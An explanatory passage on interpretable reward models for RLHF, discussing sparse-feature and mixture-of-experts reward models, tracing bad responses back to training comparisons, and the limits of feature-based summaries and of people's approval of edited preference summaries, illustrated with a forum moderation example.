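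Readable features can also reduce the amount of labelled data a reward model needs. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 256 features that were active more often in good responses than in bad ones, or the reverse. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, it beat most of the alternatives on tests of truthfulness and safety. But it combines the features in a small neural network, so no single weight shows how much a feature counts.

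In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) divided a reward model into several "experts", each with its own way of scoring. A router sets how much each expert counts for each prompt. In the conventional version, the experts behaved alike. The researchers changed the training so that the router used few experts at a time and the experts differed from one another. On questions from Reddit, each expert then specialised in a recognisable subject, such as cooking or fiction. Of the prompts that the router sent most strongly to an expert, 84.8% came from that expert's main subject, compared with 60.8% in the conventional version.

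This reduced accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, but it made the model much easier to adapt. With 50 examples of a new set of preferences, accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the conventional version. The explanation shows which expert handles cooking questions, but not what that expert rewards in an answer.

### Tracing a bad response to its comparisons

A moderator who sees a bad reply may want to know which earlier choices produced it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, published in December 2025, look for training comparisons that resemble the bad response in the reward model's own features, φ. They try to write the response as a weighted average of the differences in those comparisons:

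φ(bad response) = Σ ωᵢ [φ(preferredᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ)]

The weights ωᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The software adds the closest comparisons one at a time until such an average exists. If none exists even with all the data, it uses the nearest point that can be written this way.

The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the same average explains the score. Suppose two comparisons have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores their replies 1.5 and 0.5 apart, respectively. The bad reply's score is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. On the forum, a reply with five apologies might lead back to comparisons from a week when the moderators had hidden hundreds of comments by mistake, which made the apologies appropriate then but not now.

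For that reason, the method reverses the reward model's training on those comparisons instead of just deleting them and starting again. It takes gradient steps that make the comparisons' outcomes less likely. It then trains the language model on the reward model's new scores, but only for prompts that had produced bad responses. For the other prompts, a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour.

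The researchers tested this on dialogue and summaries with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model's responses beat those of a model trained only on demonstrations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method raised this win rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Results also improved with an open reward model as the judge, but that same model had labelled the bad responses.

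Liu and colleagues treat the better responses as evidence that their method identified the right comparisons. This goes too far, because the improved models had received extra training on prompts with known problems, while the originals had not. A fairer test would reverse the training on an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons. If that improved the responses just as much, the method would still be useful for improving a model, but the forum should not rely on it to find out which choices caused the problems.

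### What a readable summary leaves out

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a readable account may be incomplete, and the evidence supports it. On average, Movva and colleagues' features missed about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and on HH-RLHF they missed 70% of it. The method uses only the responses, not the prompts, so it can't easily represent a preference that depends on the question. It probably also misses whether a response is correct. For example, a reply that cites rule 4 when the comment broke rule 5 could have almost the same features as a correct one.

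The names are incomplete too. In tests on all seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features had names that passed the significance test. The average correlation between a name and its feature was 0.33, so the name accounts for about 11% of the variation in the feature. Zhang and colleagues give an example without remarking on it. One feature that raises their model's scores is named "ethical considerations", but it is also active on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who increased the feature's weight to make a model more ethical might get more replies with polite endings.

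Adding features makes an account more complete but harder to read. Zhang and colleagues' largest model matched ordinary reward models, but it used 192 active features for each response, chosen from about 65,000. A moderator could check four features for each response but could hardly check 192.

An incomplete account of people's preferences can still reveal a fault in the data. To correct the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues needed to be right about only one feature, and the increase in accuracy on new safety questions confirmed that they were. But finding nothing objectionable among 32 features doesn't show that a forum's data are safe, because the features could leave out a harmful preference.

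### When people like a summary that predicts no better

An account can also please people without being more accurate. After making their choices, participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments compared two summaries of their preferences, one with their edits and one without. Positive numbers in the table mean that they preferred the edited one.

| Type of edit | Domain | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited summary |
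|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Choose levels | Moral dilemmas | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Affirm or remove | Movies | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Choose levels | Movies | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

People preferred the edited summary in every case, but their preference was weakest where the edits had improved accuracy the most. On movies, affirming or removing inferences did not improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting summary and rated the corresponding model's prediction for a new pair of movies as more accurate. They may have recognised their own edits in the summary, which would make it feel right whether or not it predicted new preferences.

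The comparison is inexact because people judged slightly different models from the ones whose accuracy was measured. The researchers calculated the changes in accuracy afterwards, with better settings than the software had used during the experiment. Even so, approval is a poor substitute for a test on new choices. The same caution applies to the judgements of three outside researchers, who reviewed 47 of Movva and colleagues' features and rated 41 helpful.

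People may have good reasons to want a summary they can edit, even if it doesn't improve the predictions. A moderator might remove "prefers harsh replies" because it describes past choices the moderator now regrets. The edited model would predict those choices less accurately but better represent the moderator's considered view. Measuring accuracy on past choices therefore can't show whether an edit reflects that view or merely flatters the moderator.

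To distinguish them, the forum could save each moderator's summary with and without edits, wait a month, and test which version better predicts the moderator's choices between new replies. It could also show each moderator a colleague's edited summary without telling them it isn't their own. If moderators approve of that summary almost as much as their own, their approval is weak evidence that a summary is accurate.
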